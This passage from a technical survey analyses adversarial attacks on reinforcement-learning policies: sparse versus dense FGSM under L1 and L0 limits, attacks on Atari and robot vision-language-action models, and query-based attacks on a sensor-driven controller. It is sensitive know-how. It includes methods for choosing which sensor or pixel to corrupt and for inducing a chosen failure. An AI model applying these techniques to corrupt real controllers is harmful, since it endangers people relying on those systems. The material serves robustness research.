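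The attack in Huang and colleagues can change more than one input. It perturbs the "highest-impact dimensions", taking the inputs in order of decreasing gradient size and pushing each to its minimum or maximum until the budget runs out. (The printed formula for this ordering uses the gradient with respect to the weights θ, but it only makes sense with the gradient with respect to the observation x.) For a linear loss, this procedure is optimal if the attacker skips inputs that are already at their limit in the direction that increases the loss.

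The van's battery reading can also be too close to its maximum to take the whole change. If it is 0.92 and every other reading is 0.5, it can rise by only 0.08. The attack then applies the remaining 0.06 to the next steepest input, lowering the reported distance to 0.44. The gain is 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.6 = 0.108, compared with 0.126 when the battery reading can take the whole change. An attack that ignored the range and then clipped the result would keep only the battery change, for a gain of 0.072.

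An L1 limit gives a one-dimension attack only if the input with the largest gradient can change by εd without leaving its range. For a seven-input controller with that input in the middle of its range, this condition is met up to ε = 0.071. For the Atari policies, ε would have to be at most about 0.00002, far below the smallest step of an 8-bit image.

### Why L1 and L0 are confused

An L1 limit restricts only the total amount of change, so the dense perturbation meets it as well as the pooled one does. People often treat it as a limit on the number of inputs changed, because the pooled attack changes so few. Huang and colleagues introduce it this way, as the constraint to use when an attacker wants to alter only a small number of features.

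The pooled attack is sparse because it maximises a linear function under the L1 limit. With two inputs, the permitted perturbations form a diamond centred on zero. A linear function reaches its maximum over the diamond at a corner, and at each corner only one input changes. If the function curves, the maximum may lie elsewhere.

An L0 limit alone doesn't bound a linear loss, because the attacker can change one input by any amount. An L0 attack therefore needs a second limit, such as a cap of ε or the input's range. For example, *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce, 2019) looks for the fewest pixels that need to change to alter a classifier's decision, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1.

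The choice of second limit can change which input the attacker picks. With the battery reading at 0.92 and the other readings at 0.5, the battery has the steepest slope, but raising it to 1 gains only 0.072. Lowering the reported distance from 0.5 to 0 gains 0.30 if the slope stays constant. An L0 attacker limited only by the range would therefore choose the distance, while one capped at ε = 0.02 would choose the battery.

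The first-order L1 problem is also much easier to solve than the L0 problem on a real network. The L1 problem requires one gradient and a sort. For the L0 problem, *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that finding the smallest number of changes is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. The paper's approximate method searches over the values of each group of inputs. Single-pixel changes to 20 digit images of 28 × 28 pixels require 15,680 one-dimensional searches, and the number of groups grows very quickly with their size.

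The difficulty largely disappears on a small controller. The van's controller has seven inputs, which form 21 pairs. An attacker who can query the policy could test 100 values of each input with 700 evaluations and find the best single change on that grid without a gradient or a linear approximation.

Experiments on image classifiers confirm that an L1 limit doesn't guarantee a sparse attack. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026) attacked nine network architectures on four image datasets under Lp limits with p from 1 to 2. They adjusted each attack's strength until accuracy fell to a third of its original value. They measured how unevenly each attack spread its change over the image, using two indices that treat many tiny changes as nearly sparse.

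L1 (p = 1) did not always give the sparsest perturbations. Both indices had a peak near p = 1.3, and for networks trained on attacked images this was the highest point of the curve. On these networks, a count of changed pixels (the L0 measure) showed that attacks with p close to 1 altered a large fraction of the image.

According to the first-order formula, the best step under a general Lp limit changes each input in proportion to the size of its slope, |gᵢ|, raised to the power 1/(p − 1). At p = 1.01 the power is 100, so an input whose slope is 90% as steep as the steepest would move less than a ten-thousandth as far as the input with the steepest slope.

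Unlike this single step, the attacks that Eilers and colleagues ran take many steps, recompute the gradient as they go, and keep pixels within range, which spreads the budget. Attacking a resistant network also takes a larger budget to bring its accuracy down to a third, and a larger budget has to spread over more pixels.

The choice of algorithm also affected how many pixels changed. At p = 1, Eilers and colleagues used a projected gradient method designed for the L1 limit. From p = 1.01 upwards, they used a Frank–Wolfe method, which solves the linearised problem at each step and moves part of the way towards the solution. For most models, the projected method changed more pixels, even though the L1 norm is usually associated with sparsity.

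### When the linear estimate fails

The pooled attack relies on the slope of the loss over a distance of εd, which for the van is seven times as far as in FGSM. The leading error of a linear estimate grows with the square of the change, so the error from curvature in the battery reading alone is 49 times as large.

The softmax loss is convex in the Q-values, so it never falls below its linear approximation at the starting point. If the Q-values were linear in the observation, the loss would rise by at least the predicted gain. It can rise by less only because the network's Q-values aren't linear in the observation.

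Suppose the loss has a slope of 0.9 in the battery reading at the true observation, but the slope declines steadily as the reading rises, reaches zero at an increase of 0.10, and turns negative beyond that. The other six slopes stay constant. The dense attack's gain drops only slightly, from 0.047 to 0.045. The pooled attack raises the reading past the point where the loss peaks, so its gain drops from 0.126 to 0.038, less than the dense attack's.

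Stopping at 0.10 would bring the single-input gain back up to 0.045. An attacker can find such a point by trying several step lengths, as Pattanaik and colleagues did with their gradient attack. But the attacker can use the L1 budget better by taking smaller steps. With ten steps of 0.014, each applied to whichever input is steepest at the time, the attacker raises the battery reading three times. By then the slope for the battery reading has fallen below 0.6, so the other seven steps lower the reported distance. The total gain is 0.089, nearly twice the dense attack's, with the same budget of 0.14 and two inputs changed.

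In this example, the L1 limit still allows a much stronger attack, but not one that a single large step can produce. Testing with only the one-step pooled attack could therefore underestimate what an L1 attacker can do to a policy whose outputs curve sharply.

A perturbation can raise the loss without changing the action. One with a lower predicted gain may still change the action, because a change of 0.14 may move a reading to a value that was rare in training, where the policy's response is hard to predict from the slope at the starting point.

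### Sparse attacks on image classifiers

Attacks that change only a few inputs were used on classifiers before they were used on policies. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which scores a classifier's inputs using the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. JSMA changes the inputs with the highest scores and repeats the process until the label changes or it has altered too many inputs.

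Sheatsley and colleagues give a slightly simplified version of the score. An input scores zero if the slope of the correct class has the same sign as the sum of the slopes of the other classes, since changing that input would push the correct class and the others in the same direction. Otherwise, the score is the absolute value of the correct class's slope multiplied by the sum of the other slopes.

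The score also applies to Q-values. In the earlier example with three actions, the preferred action A had slopes of 1 and −2 in the two inputs. The other two actions' slopes add up to −1 in input 1 and 1 in input 2. The scores are −1 and 2, so the attack raises input 2, which also has the steepest slope under Huang's loss. The two rules can pick different inputs, because the gradient of Huang's loss gives more weight to the more likely alternatives, while the saliency score weights them all equally.

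JSMA limits the number of inputs changed much more tightly than the size of each change. The implementation in CleverHans, a library of attacks, has one setting for the change to each chosen input and another for the largest share of inputs the attack may alter. The default change is 1, the full range of a pixel. JSMA also computes the gradient of every output, so it takes more computation than FGSM when there are many classes or actions.

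The one-pixel attack (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2019) is an extreme form of sparse attack that changes a single pixel of an image. A pixel in a colour image consists of three numbers, so the attack can alter three input dimensions. *SparseFool* (Modas, 2019) also describes an attack that changes only a few pixels.

Later work doesn't support a general ranking of sparse and dense attacks. Sheatsley and colleagues built 576 attacks from the parts of known ones and tested them on seven datasets. The best attacks depended heavily on the kind of data, on the norm and amount of computation used to measure the attacker's effort, and on whether the model had trained on attacked inputs. Eilers and colleagues found that training on attacked inputs was particularly effective against sparse attacks. But their training examples included L1 attacks, so the finding may not extend to models trained only on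 dense ones.

### What an "L1" option returns

For an L1 attack, some attack libraries return a change to a single input dimension, while others have returned a dense perturbation.

The one-step L1 attack in CleverHans is sparse. The code for its projected gradient attack does not allow the L1 option because the one-step method "changes only one pixel at a time", and it points users to SparseL1Descent, a separate attack that lets them control how many inputs each step changes. In IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils*, the one-step rule finds the gradient entry with the largest absolute value and applies the whole budget to the matching input, in the direction of that entry's sign. If several entries tie, it divides the budget equally among them. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.optimization.gradient_processing* follows the same rule.

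An older version of CleverHans handled L1 differently in its momentum attack, which accumulates gradients over several steps. It divided the accumulated gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The resulting perturbation had the right L1 size, but it changed every input dimension where the accumulated gradient was non-zero.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), another widely used library, had the same problem in its one-step attack. In GitHub's *[FIX + Enhancement] FGM and PGD*, Élie Goudout pointed out that dividing by the L1 norm wasn't optimal and proposed changing the steepest input instead. His code change also added the general solution for any Lp limit. Trusted-AI's *ART 1.18.0* release notes list the fix.

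In the van example, the old rule with a budget of 0.14 would raise the battery reading by 0.054 and change the other six inputs by smaller amounts. Its gain would be 0.083, compared with 0.126 for the pooled attack. Results reported for an "L1" attack made with an earlier version of ART are therefore results for a dense attack that is weaker than the L1 limit allows.

The torchattacks library documents its FGSM attack for L∞ only. It offers L1 in a different method, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the output.

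Even a correct L1 routine may not reproduce Huang and colleagues' attack on images. The routine may put the whole budget on one pixel and then clip that pixel to its valid range, without distributing the remainder to other pixels. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the budget is 28, clipping would discard more than 96% of the budget.

In the code from IRT SystemX, the ε that the user enters is the total L1 budget and isn't multiplied by the number of inputs. For the van, entering 0.02 with the L1 option gives the capped attack, with a gain of 0.018, and the user has to enter 0.14 to get the pooled attack.

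## Results on policies that read images: from all pixels to one

To first order, the pooled attack should do more damage than standard FGSM at the same ε. Huang and colleagues found that it did on policies that play Atari games from the screen. Two years later, another group made some Atari policies play much worse by changing a single pixel, but they found the pixel by search instead of following a gradient.

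### Four Atari games

Huang and colleagues trained policies to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They used DQN and two algorithms that learn action probabilities directly, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) and TRPO (trust region policy optimization). For each pairing of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights, then kept at most three that scored within 80% of the maximum. Some pairings, such as A3C on Seaquest, had only one policy left. All the policies had the same network architecture. Each result is an average over ten runs.

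Dense FGSM with ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. The DQN policies were more vulnerable than the others, especially to the dense attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The L1 attack did the most damage at equal ε.

A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Saving the altered image in 8 bits would round the pixels back to their original values and undo the attack. The attacker therefore has to change the network's decimal inputs after any such rounding. An attacker who tampers with an 8-bit video feed would need an ε of at least half a step, about 0.002.

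At the same ε, the L1 attack must spread its budget of about 28 over at least 29 values. Those values can make up as little as 0.1% of the inputs, but some of the pixels can change from black to white, which makes the attack far easier to see than the dense one.

Huang and colleagues illustrate both attacks on a DQN policy playing Pong. In each case, the policy chooses a good move from the original image and misses the ball after the attack. The dense perturbation is invisible, while the L1 perturbation adds a false ball below the real one.

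### Attacking a policy through a substitute

Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who lacked the target's weights but could train their own policy on the same game. If the attacker's policy was trained with the same algorithm as the target's, the attack was weaker than with full access to the target. It was weaker still if the algorithms differed, but for most games it lowered the score significantly, particularly at larger ε.

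The L1 attack lost much less of its effect in transfer. For most pairings of game and algorithm, an L1 perturbation computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm was nearly as damaging as one computed on the target. The false ball suggests a reason, which the experiment didn't test. Any policy that plays Pong well has to follow the ball, so a second ball may mislead all such policies, while a dense pattern of tiny changes depends more on the details of one network.

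Training a substitute policy requires access to the game. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) removes this requirement. The attacker can intercept and alter the images on the way to the policy, and may also observe its actions or rewards, but can't interact with the environment. The attacker trains a "proxy" network on the intercepted data and computes FGSM perturbations from the proxy's gradients.

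| Proxy | Signal overheard besides the images | What the proxy predicts | Damage to the target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Actions | The policy's next action | Comparable to a substitute policy trained on the game |
| Assessor | Rewards | The return from the current state | Usually needs a larger ε for the same damage |
| Psychic | None | The next image | Usually less than the imitator; about equal on Breakout |

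The psychic proxy is trained without information about the policy's goal or possible actions. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that it still works because predicting the next image requires some of the same features as playing the game, such as the positions of the ball and paddle. They suggest that it did well on Breakout because each image in that game fully determines the next.

These tests covered DQN and PPO policies on four games, with L∞ and L2 limits. They didn't include an L1 attack, so the strong transfer of L1 perturbations between policies may not carry over to proxies. Taking several gradient steps instead of one helped little. Inkawhich and colleagues think repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to the proxy.

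They also found that small random noise alone significantly lowered the scores of ordinary Atari policies, which were trained without noisy images. They therefore added noise when training every policy they later attacked. Huang and colleagues reported no comparison with random noise, so some of the damage at their larger values of ε may reflect a weakness to noise in general.

### One pixel, found by search

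In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) asked how few pixels an attacker needs to change. They tested policies trained with DQN, PPO and two actor-critic algorithms, A2C and ACKTR, on six games: Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and BeamRider. Their attacker can submit any image to the policy and see the resulting action probabilities, but has no access to gradients. For DQN, the probabilities come from a softmax.

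The attacker looks for pixels with a genetic algorithm. Each candidate specifies a row, a column and a change in brightness for every pixel to be altered, and the new brightness may be anything from 0 to 255. The algorithm scores a candidate by

D = (highest probability of any other action) − (probability of the original action).

If D is positive, a policy that always takes its most probable action will switch to a different one. The algorithm keeps the best two of ten candidates, creates new ones by recombining and randomly changing candidates, and repeats. It stops when D becomes positive or after 400 queries. Like Huang's loss, D rewards any change of action, whether or not the new action is bad.

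On Breakout, changing one pixel cut the scores of all four policies by more than half. On Qbert, changing two pixels reduced the DQN policy's score from about 10,000 to 0. In most games, changing four pixels or fewer defeated the policies almost completely. The results are averages over 30 runs, and the attacker altered only the frames on which the policy's confidence in its action was above average.

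A policy that scored well without an attack was not necessarily robust to one. On Space Invaders, the A2C policy started with a higher score than the DQN policy, but its score fell faster as the number of altered pixels grew.

The search is often quicker when it starts from the pixel that worked on the previous attacked frame. Qu and colleagues compared this with a random start on four frames from each game, and on many of them the random start took much longer or failed. In some cases the old pixel worked again without further search, so an attacker may not need hundreds of queries for every frame.

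The size of a one-pixel change depends heavily on the norm. The table assumes that each changed value moves across its full range, except in the dense attack. Qu and colleagues' formula doesn't specify which of the four stacked images contains the altered pixel, so "one pixel" could mean anywhere from one to four input dimensions.

| Perturbation | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ε = 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 28 | 28,224 |
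| Pooled budget, ε = 0.001 | 1 | 5.3 | 28 | 29 |
| One pixel in one image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same pixel in all four images | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The single-pixel change has a much smaller L1 norm than Huang's perturbations at ε = 0.001. It would match the L1 norm of a pooled attack with ε between 0.00004 and 0.00014, but its L∞ norm is a thousand times larger than that of the dense attack.

### Whether a gradient would find the same pixel

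Qu and colleagues show that in some games there is often a single pixel that can be altered to change the policy's action. They don't show that this is the pixel with the steepest gradient, which both one-dimension versions of FGSM would pick. They also provide no evidence about the capped version, which would change the pixel by only ε.

Their scores also do not set an upper limit on what a gradient attack could achieve. An image with 7,056 positions and 256 brightness levels has about 1.8 million possible one-pixel changes, and the search tries at most 400 of them. A gradient attack might find a pixel that the search missed. It might instead pick a pixel with a steep slope whose effect disappears when its brightness changes by more than a small amount.

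Tests on image classifiers suggest that the second problem is common. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how well the gradient predicts the change in a classifier's margin when one pixel is set to an extreme colour. The margin is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. The correlation between predicted and actual change was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine classifiers of small photographs, and −0.21 to 0.04 on five classifiers of larger photographs.

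The pixels with the largest gradients could be the worst ones to change. On two of the classifiers for larger photographs, changing a pixel from the top 0.1% should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, based on the gradient. Instead, the margin rose by 0.02 to 0.05, which moved the classifier further from a wrong answer.

The sign of the gradient was more reliable than its size. A colour pixel has eight extreme values, since each of its three channels can go to its minimum or maximum. On the nine small-photograph classifiers, the value given by the gradient's signs was the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. So a gradient may be a fair guide to whether a given pixel should become lighter or darker, but a poor guide to which pixel to change.

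These measurements come from partway through attacks that had already altered other pixels, and none involved a policy. An Atari screen has flat backgrounds and a few small moving objects, so its gradients may behave differently. Still, the pooled attack depends on the same kind of prediction that failed in these measurements.

The same paper recommends using the gradient to suggest pixels and keeping a change only if it increases the loss. On 17 of 18 test settings, this combined method was stronger than a standard group of three sparse attacks or within one percentage point of it. When the attack kept every suggested change without checking the loss, its failure rate on the images was 9 to 29 percentage points higher. Pattanaik and colleagues check candidate steps on the same principle.

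### Single-step attacks on current robot policies

Much of the recent work on image-reading policies concerns vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA model takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bread in the basket", and outputs movements for a robot arm. These models learn largely from recorded demonstrations rather than by trial and error, but FGSM can still be applied to them because it requires only a gradient from the action back to the image.

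Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested three VLA models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. OpenVLA-OFT maps the image and instruction directly to an action. DeepThinkVLA first writes out a plan, and RD-VLA refines an internal representation 12 times before acting. For DeepThinkVLA, the attacker's loss was the cross-entropy with the action the model chose on the clean image, as in Huang and colleagues (2017).

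Each number in the table is the percentage of tasks completed over 600 episodes. PGD takes ten steps. The limits of 4/255 and 8/255 are about 16 and 31 times the ε of 0.001 used in the Atari experiment.

| Change to the camera image | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 93.0 | 89.2 |
| FGSM, ε = 4/255 | 83.8 | 75.0 | 87.7 (transfer) |
| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 83.5 | 55.8 | 65.2 (transfer) |
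| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 35.2 | 75.5 | 0.0 |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 18.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 89.0 | 92.7 | 14.8 |

Trinh and colleagues attacked RD-VLA with FGSM perturbations computed on DeepThinkVLA, so those two figures probably understate how effective FGSM could be with RD-VLA's own gradients.

FGSM alone would have ranked the models wrongly. OpenVLA-OFT completed far more tasks than DeepThinkVLA under FGSM at 8/255, but far fewer under PGD. Doubling ε from 4/255 to 8/255 under FGSM barely affected OpenVLA-OFT, while taking ten steps at 4/255 reduced its success rate to 35.2%. Trinh and colleagues attribute the gap to curvature in the part of the network that produces the action. If they are right, the gradient direction at the original image stops being useful well before the perturbation reaches its full size. On DeepThinkVLA, one step was as effective as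 ten at 4/255.

PGD also did more damage than FGSM in a check on the original OpenVLA, a widely used open model, with a different set of simulated tasks. It did more damage on every task, by an average of 17.2 percentage points. The attacker had full access to the model in these tests. Extra steps had brought little benefit against the Atari policies that Inkawhich and colleagues attacked through proxies, so the case for a multi-step attack is stronger when the attacker has the target's own gradients.

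*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) reports a smaller test of OpenVLA, in which the success rate under ten-step PGD fell from 83% at ε = 2/255 to 67% at 4/255, 33% at 8/255 and 0% at 16/255. Each figure comes from only six episodes, so the true rates could be quite different.

The attacker's objective also matters on robots. *FreezeVLA* (2025) tried to make models stop acting, regardless of the instruction they received. Ordinary PGD succeeded in 17.0% of cases on average against OpenVLA, and in 2.5% against another model, π0. The paper's strongest method, which optimises the image against many rewordings of the instruction, raised these figures to 95.4% and 59.8%.

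### Patches: many pixels in one place

Most recent sparse attacks on robot policies use patches. The attacker changes only a small region of the image, but by as much as necessary. An attacker can also print a patch and put it in front of the camera, which isn't feasible with a dense perturbation recomputed for every frame.

A patch is still much larger than the one or two pixels in Qu and colleagues' experiments. *DRIFT* (2026) uses a patch 32 pixels across, which covers about 2% of the image from a camera on the robot's wrist. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses patches of 50 × 50 pixels.

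*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that its patches made OpenVLA fail every LIBERO task when the attacker had full access to the model. Without that access, the failure rate was 86.0% with simulated patches and 79.3% with physical ones. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the tasks with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary patch, so covering part of the scene accounts for some of the failures. On a real robot arm, placing the printed patch in the camera's view made the arm take the attacker's chosen action, and removing it let the arm resume its task.

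Patches have also become less tied to one model. The 2025 paper on model-agnostic attacks describes two earlier patch methods as difficult to transfer beyond OpenVLA. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) tested its patches on five robot policies and reports that they also worked on policies whose internals the attacker could not access.

### Dense and sparse attacks on the same robot policy

*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison between dense and sparse attacks on a VLA model. The attacker can access the part of OpenVLA that processes images but not the part that chooses actions. The attack uses PGD to make the model's internal representation of the altered image as different as possible from that of the original. The dense version follows the gradient across the whole image, while the sparse version follows it only in the 10% of image regions the model attends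 to most. Both have the same cap on the change to each pixel.

| Cap per pixel | Random noise | Dense attack | Sparse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 24.25% | 39.15% | 39.10% |
| 4/255 | 25.15% | 90.70% | 91.38% |
| 8/255 | 23.93% | 100% | 100% |

The figures are failure rates over 2,000 episodes. Without an attack, OpenVLA failed 23.50% of tasks. The dense and sparse attacks did equally well within the precision of the test. At 4/255, their failure rates differed by 0.68 points, which is less than the variation expected by chance.

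This sparse attack resembles the capped one-dimension attack, but it changes a tenth of the image instead of one input. To first order, it can come close to the dense attack only if the policy's sensitivity is concentrated in the chosen regions. The two attacks had equal results at 2/255, where neither was near 100%, which is consistent with this.

Both attacks start from random noise over the whole image, which weakens this reading. The "sparse" perturbation also changes pixels outside the chosen regions, so it isn't sparse in the L0 sense, although the noise does little by itself.

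A third version of the attack multiplies the gradient by the model's attention before taking its sign. Attention weights are positive, so this should leave almost every sign, and so almost every step, unchanged. Yet Zhang and colleagues report a failure rate of 47.35% for it at 2/255, about eight percentage points above the dense attack. Their code may differ from the published formula, or results may vary more between runs than expected for this number of episodes. Either possibility makes the close match between the dense and sparse attacks less reliable.

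With the same per-pixel cap and a tenth of the area, the sparse attack's gradient steps can also add only about a tenth of the L1 change available to the dense attack. A matched test would let the sparse attack make larger changes to each pixel, up to the same L1 total.

None of these robot experiments includes such a test, and none limits the attacker to a few pixels. A roughly matched comparison would be easy to set up. A patch that covers 2% of an image and changes every value it covers by the full range has the same L1 size as a dense change of 0.02, or about 5/255, which is within the range Trinh and colleagues tested. Running both attacks on the same policy would extend Huang and colleagues' 2017 comparison, which covered only Atari games, to robot policies.

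## Policies that read sensor values, and how the attacked dimension is chosen

The pooled one-dimension attack is far less constrained against a policy that reads a few sensor values than against one that reads images, because the attacker can often apply the whole L1 budget to a single reading. The first-order formula chooses the reading with the largest gradient at the current step, while other methods choose by measuring the damage over whole episodes.

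### The delivery van under attack

Wang and colleagues tested the dense, L2 and pooled attacks on the van's controller over 52 recorded trips of 38 to 57 miles. For comparison, they added two kinds of random noise to the seven readings. One moved every reading up or down by exactly ε, and the other moved each by a random amount between −ε and ε. They repeated the noise tests ten times at each ε.

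All three attacks lowered the average score more than the noise did at the same ε, and the pooled attack lowered it the most in most cases. The first-order gains predict this order, and Huang and colleagues found the same order on Atari.

Noise is a better baseline for the dense attack than for the pooled one. Noise that moves every reading by exactly ε has the same size as the FGSM perturbation under every norm, so any difference in damage must come from the gradient's signs. The pooled attack moves one reading by 7ε, while neither kind of noise moves any reading by more than ε. A matched baseline would move a randomly chosen reading by 7ε. Without one, it's unclear how much of the damage came from choosing the reading with the steepest gradient and how much from the size of the change. At ε = 0.05, a pooled attack on the battery reading would change a reported charge of 30% to 65%, which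 might mislead the controller regardless of how steeply it responds to that reading.

Wang and colleagues call the pooled attack "much easier to be detected" because it puts the whole budget into one reading. This is plausible, but they didn't test it with a detector. They also don't mention keeping altered readings between 0 and 1. Raising a reading of 0.8 by 0.35 would give 1.15, which a simple range check would catch.

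On a 40-mile trip, the van needed no fuel without an attack, but it burned 2.65 litres under the L2 attack at ε = 0.05. That limit allows a change with a Euclidean length of up to 0.13, so no reading could move by more than 13% of its range. On a 50-mile trip, the van needed its engine near the end to keep the battery above 10%. Under dense FGSM at ε = 0.02, the controller lowered the trip-length setting when it should have raised it.

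The same loss led to wasted fuel on one trip and too little charging on the other. It only makes the preferred action less likely and isn't specific to either failure. The Q-values at two moments in these trips are consistent with this. At one, the controller clearly preferred to lower the setting by 10, but after the attack its five Q-values were hard to tell apart. At the other, every action had a low Q-value and raising the setting by 10 had the highest, but the ranking looked random after the attack.

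All the scores are means over the 52 trips, and Wang and colleagues note that the attacks may not worsen every trip.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker without the controller's weights can estimate the gradient by finite differences. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended this method from image classifiers to policies. The attacker raises input i by a small amount δ, queries the policy, then lowers the input by δ and queries again. The estimated slope is

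gᵢ ≈ [J(x + δeᵢ) − J(x − δeᵢ)] / 2δ,

where eᵢ is 1 in dimension i and 0 elsewhere. Suppose that raising the van's battery reading by 0.0001 gives a loss of 0.60009 and lowering it by the same amount gives 0.59991. The estimated slope is 0.00018 ÷ 0.0002, or 0.9. For a smooth loss, the error shrinks with the square of δ.

The method takes 2d queries for d inputs, so the van's seven inputs take 14. Wang and colleagues set δ to 0.0001 and found that FGSM did nearly the same damage with estimated gradients as with exact ones.

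Estimating the slope for every pixel of an 84 × 84 image would take 14,112 queries. Xiao and colleagues reduced this number by estimating the slopes for a random sample of pixels, keeping the pixels with steep slopes, and then testing their neighbours. In a driving simulator, ten rounds of this search took about 1,200 queries per image and a hundred rounds took about 6,000. The resulting attacks did about as much damage as those based on the full estimate.

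The shortcut works because pixels with large gradients tend to be next to each other. Sensor readings such as a battery charge and a GPS coordinate aren't neighbours in this sense, but a controller with few inputs hardly needs the shortcut. Without it, a walking robot with 34 readings would take 68 queries per time step, two per reading.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to avoid new queries at every step. They averaged the estimated gradient over the first few dozen observations and added one fixed perturbation to all the later ones. In the driving simulator, this did almost as much damage as the same attack with exact gradients, while a fixed random perturbation had little effect. They ran similar attacks on controllers for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, under L∞ limits of 0.005 and 0.01. These attacks could all change every input.

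To estimate the gradient by finite differences, the attacker needs the controller's action probabilities, or Q-values to put through a softmax, because the loss depends on them. If the van's server returns only the chosen change of setting, shifting one reading by 0.0001 will almost never alter that choice, so the estimated gradient will usually be zero.

An attacker in that position can train a substitute. Wang and colleagues tried a second DQN with different weights and an implicit quantile network (IQN), which estimates a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. Perturbations from both substitutes usually outperformed random noise, and those from the DQN did more damage. All three attacks were weaker than with full access. Huang and colleagues had found that L1 perturbations lost little strength between Atari policies, but the pooled attack on the van had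 no such advantage.

### Why the steepest reading may be the wrong one

At the current step, a small change to the reading with the largest gradient can lower the probability of the preferred action more than an equally small change to any other reading. How much return the policy loses also depends on which action replaces the preferred one and on what happens afterwards.

The reading with the largest gradient is not always the best one to attack. In the van example, each change of the setting reduces the reward by 0.020, and each unit of time with the battery below 10% reduces it by 0.060. Suppose the distance reading has the largest gradient at almost every step, and altering it makes the controller change the setting needlessly at 20 steps. Those changes directly reduce the reward by 20 × 0.020 = 0.40. Suppose also that altering the battery reading changes the action only once, but at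 that step the controller fails to raise the setting, and the battery then spends 30 units of time below 10%. This reduces the reward by 30 × 0.060 = 1.80, so the battery reading is the better target.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the same objection to attacks that weight each input by the size of its gradient. These attacks change the policy's behaviour as much as possible, but the policy can often do about as well in the long run with a different action.

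Their opening example is a four-wheeled robot that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. A perturbation spread evenly over its sensor readings bent its path slightly, but it still reached the goal. When the same perturbation budget was concentrated on the readings for the area in front of it, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal. The attackers chose the front readings by hand, and the example shows only one path per attack, so it is more an illustration of the argument than a test.

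The reading with the steepest gradient can also change from one step to the next, and an attacker who controls only the battery sensor can't switch to the GPS. Such an attacker needs to know in advance which sensor is worth compromising.

### Testing each sensor over whole episodes

Chan, Wang and Yeung (2020), in *Adversarial Attack against Deep Reinforcement Learning with Static Reward Impact Map*, proposed measuring each sensor's effect directly. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, describe the procedure for single features:

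1. The attacker picks one feature of the observation and runs the policy for an episode.
2. At every step, the attacker changes that feature by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
3. The attacker repeats the run many times and records the average fall in reward.
4. After doing this for every feature, the attacker chooses the one with the largest fall and attacks only that feature once the policy is in use.

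This is the one-dimension attack with a per-dimension cap, except that the attacker chooses the dimension beforehand. The map reflects consequences that occur many steps later, including rare disasters if the sample is large enough to contain them. The gradient still sets the direction of each change, so the method can choose the right sensor but change its value in the wrong direction.

The map takes many episodes to build. Measuring each of the van's seven readings over all 52 trips would take 364 attacked trips, plus 52 without an attack, so an attacker needs a simulator or a target that nobody is watching. The best sensor to attack may also depend on ε. Changing a sensor's reading slightly may have no effect, while a larger change to the same reading may do the most harm. A map made by changing each reading by at most ε therefore isn't a reliable guide for a pooled attack that changes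 one reading by εd.

### Choosing a sensor for a particular failure

A fall in reward can come from many kinds of failure, and an attacker may want a specific one. A taxi company's rival might want a taxi to run out of fuel with a passenger on board, for example. Gross and colleagues therefore replaced the fall in reward with the change in the probability of a chosen event. They call this the property impact:

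impact = |P(event with the attack) − P(event without it)|.

They compute both probabilities exactly instead of estimating them from samples. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state turns its environment into a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Their program starts from the initial state and changes the chosen feature by ε times the sign of the gradient. It then runs the policy on the altered state to get an action and adds every state that could follow. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities for such chains, then calculates the probability of the event.

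The attacker needs the policy's weights and the environment's full transition probabilities, and the reachable states must be few enough to fit in memory. A simulator alone is enough for the reward map, so exactness adds considerable requirements.

Gross and colleagues checked the new measure against the old one by computing both maps for a simplified version of Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The sampled reward map took 300 runs per feature. In both maps, the most damaging pixels were on the chicken's path.

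The one-feature attack was then compared with dense FGSM on small environments, where all the policies were DQNs and the features were whole numbers. The one-feature attack could change its chosen feature by at most ε. The table shows how much each attack raised the probability of the failure.

| Failure | Feature changed | ε | One feature, capped | Dense FGSM | Best possible through that feature |
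|---|---|---|---|---|---|
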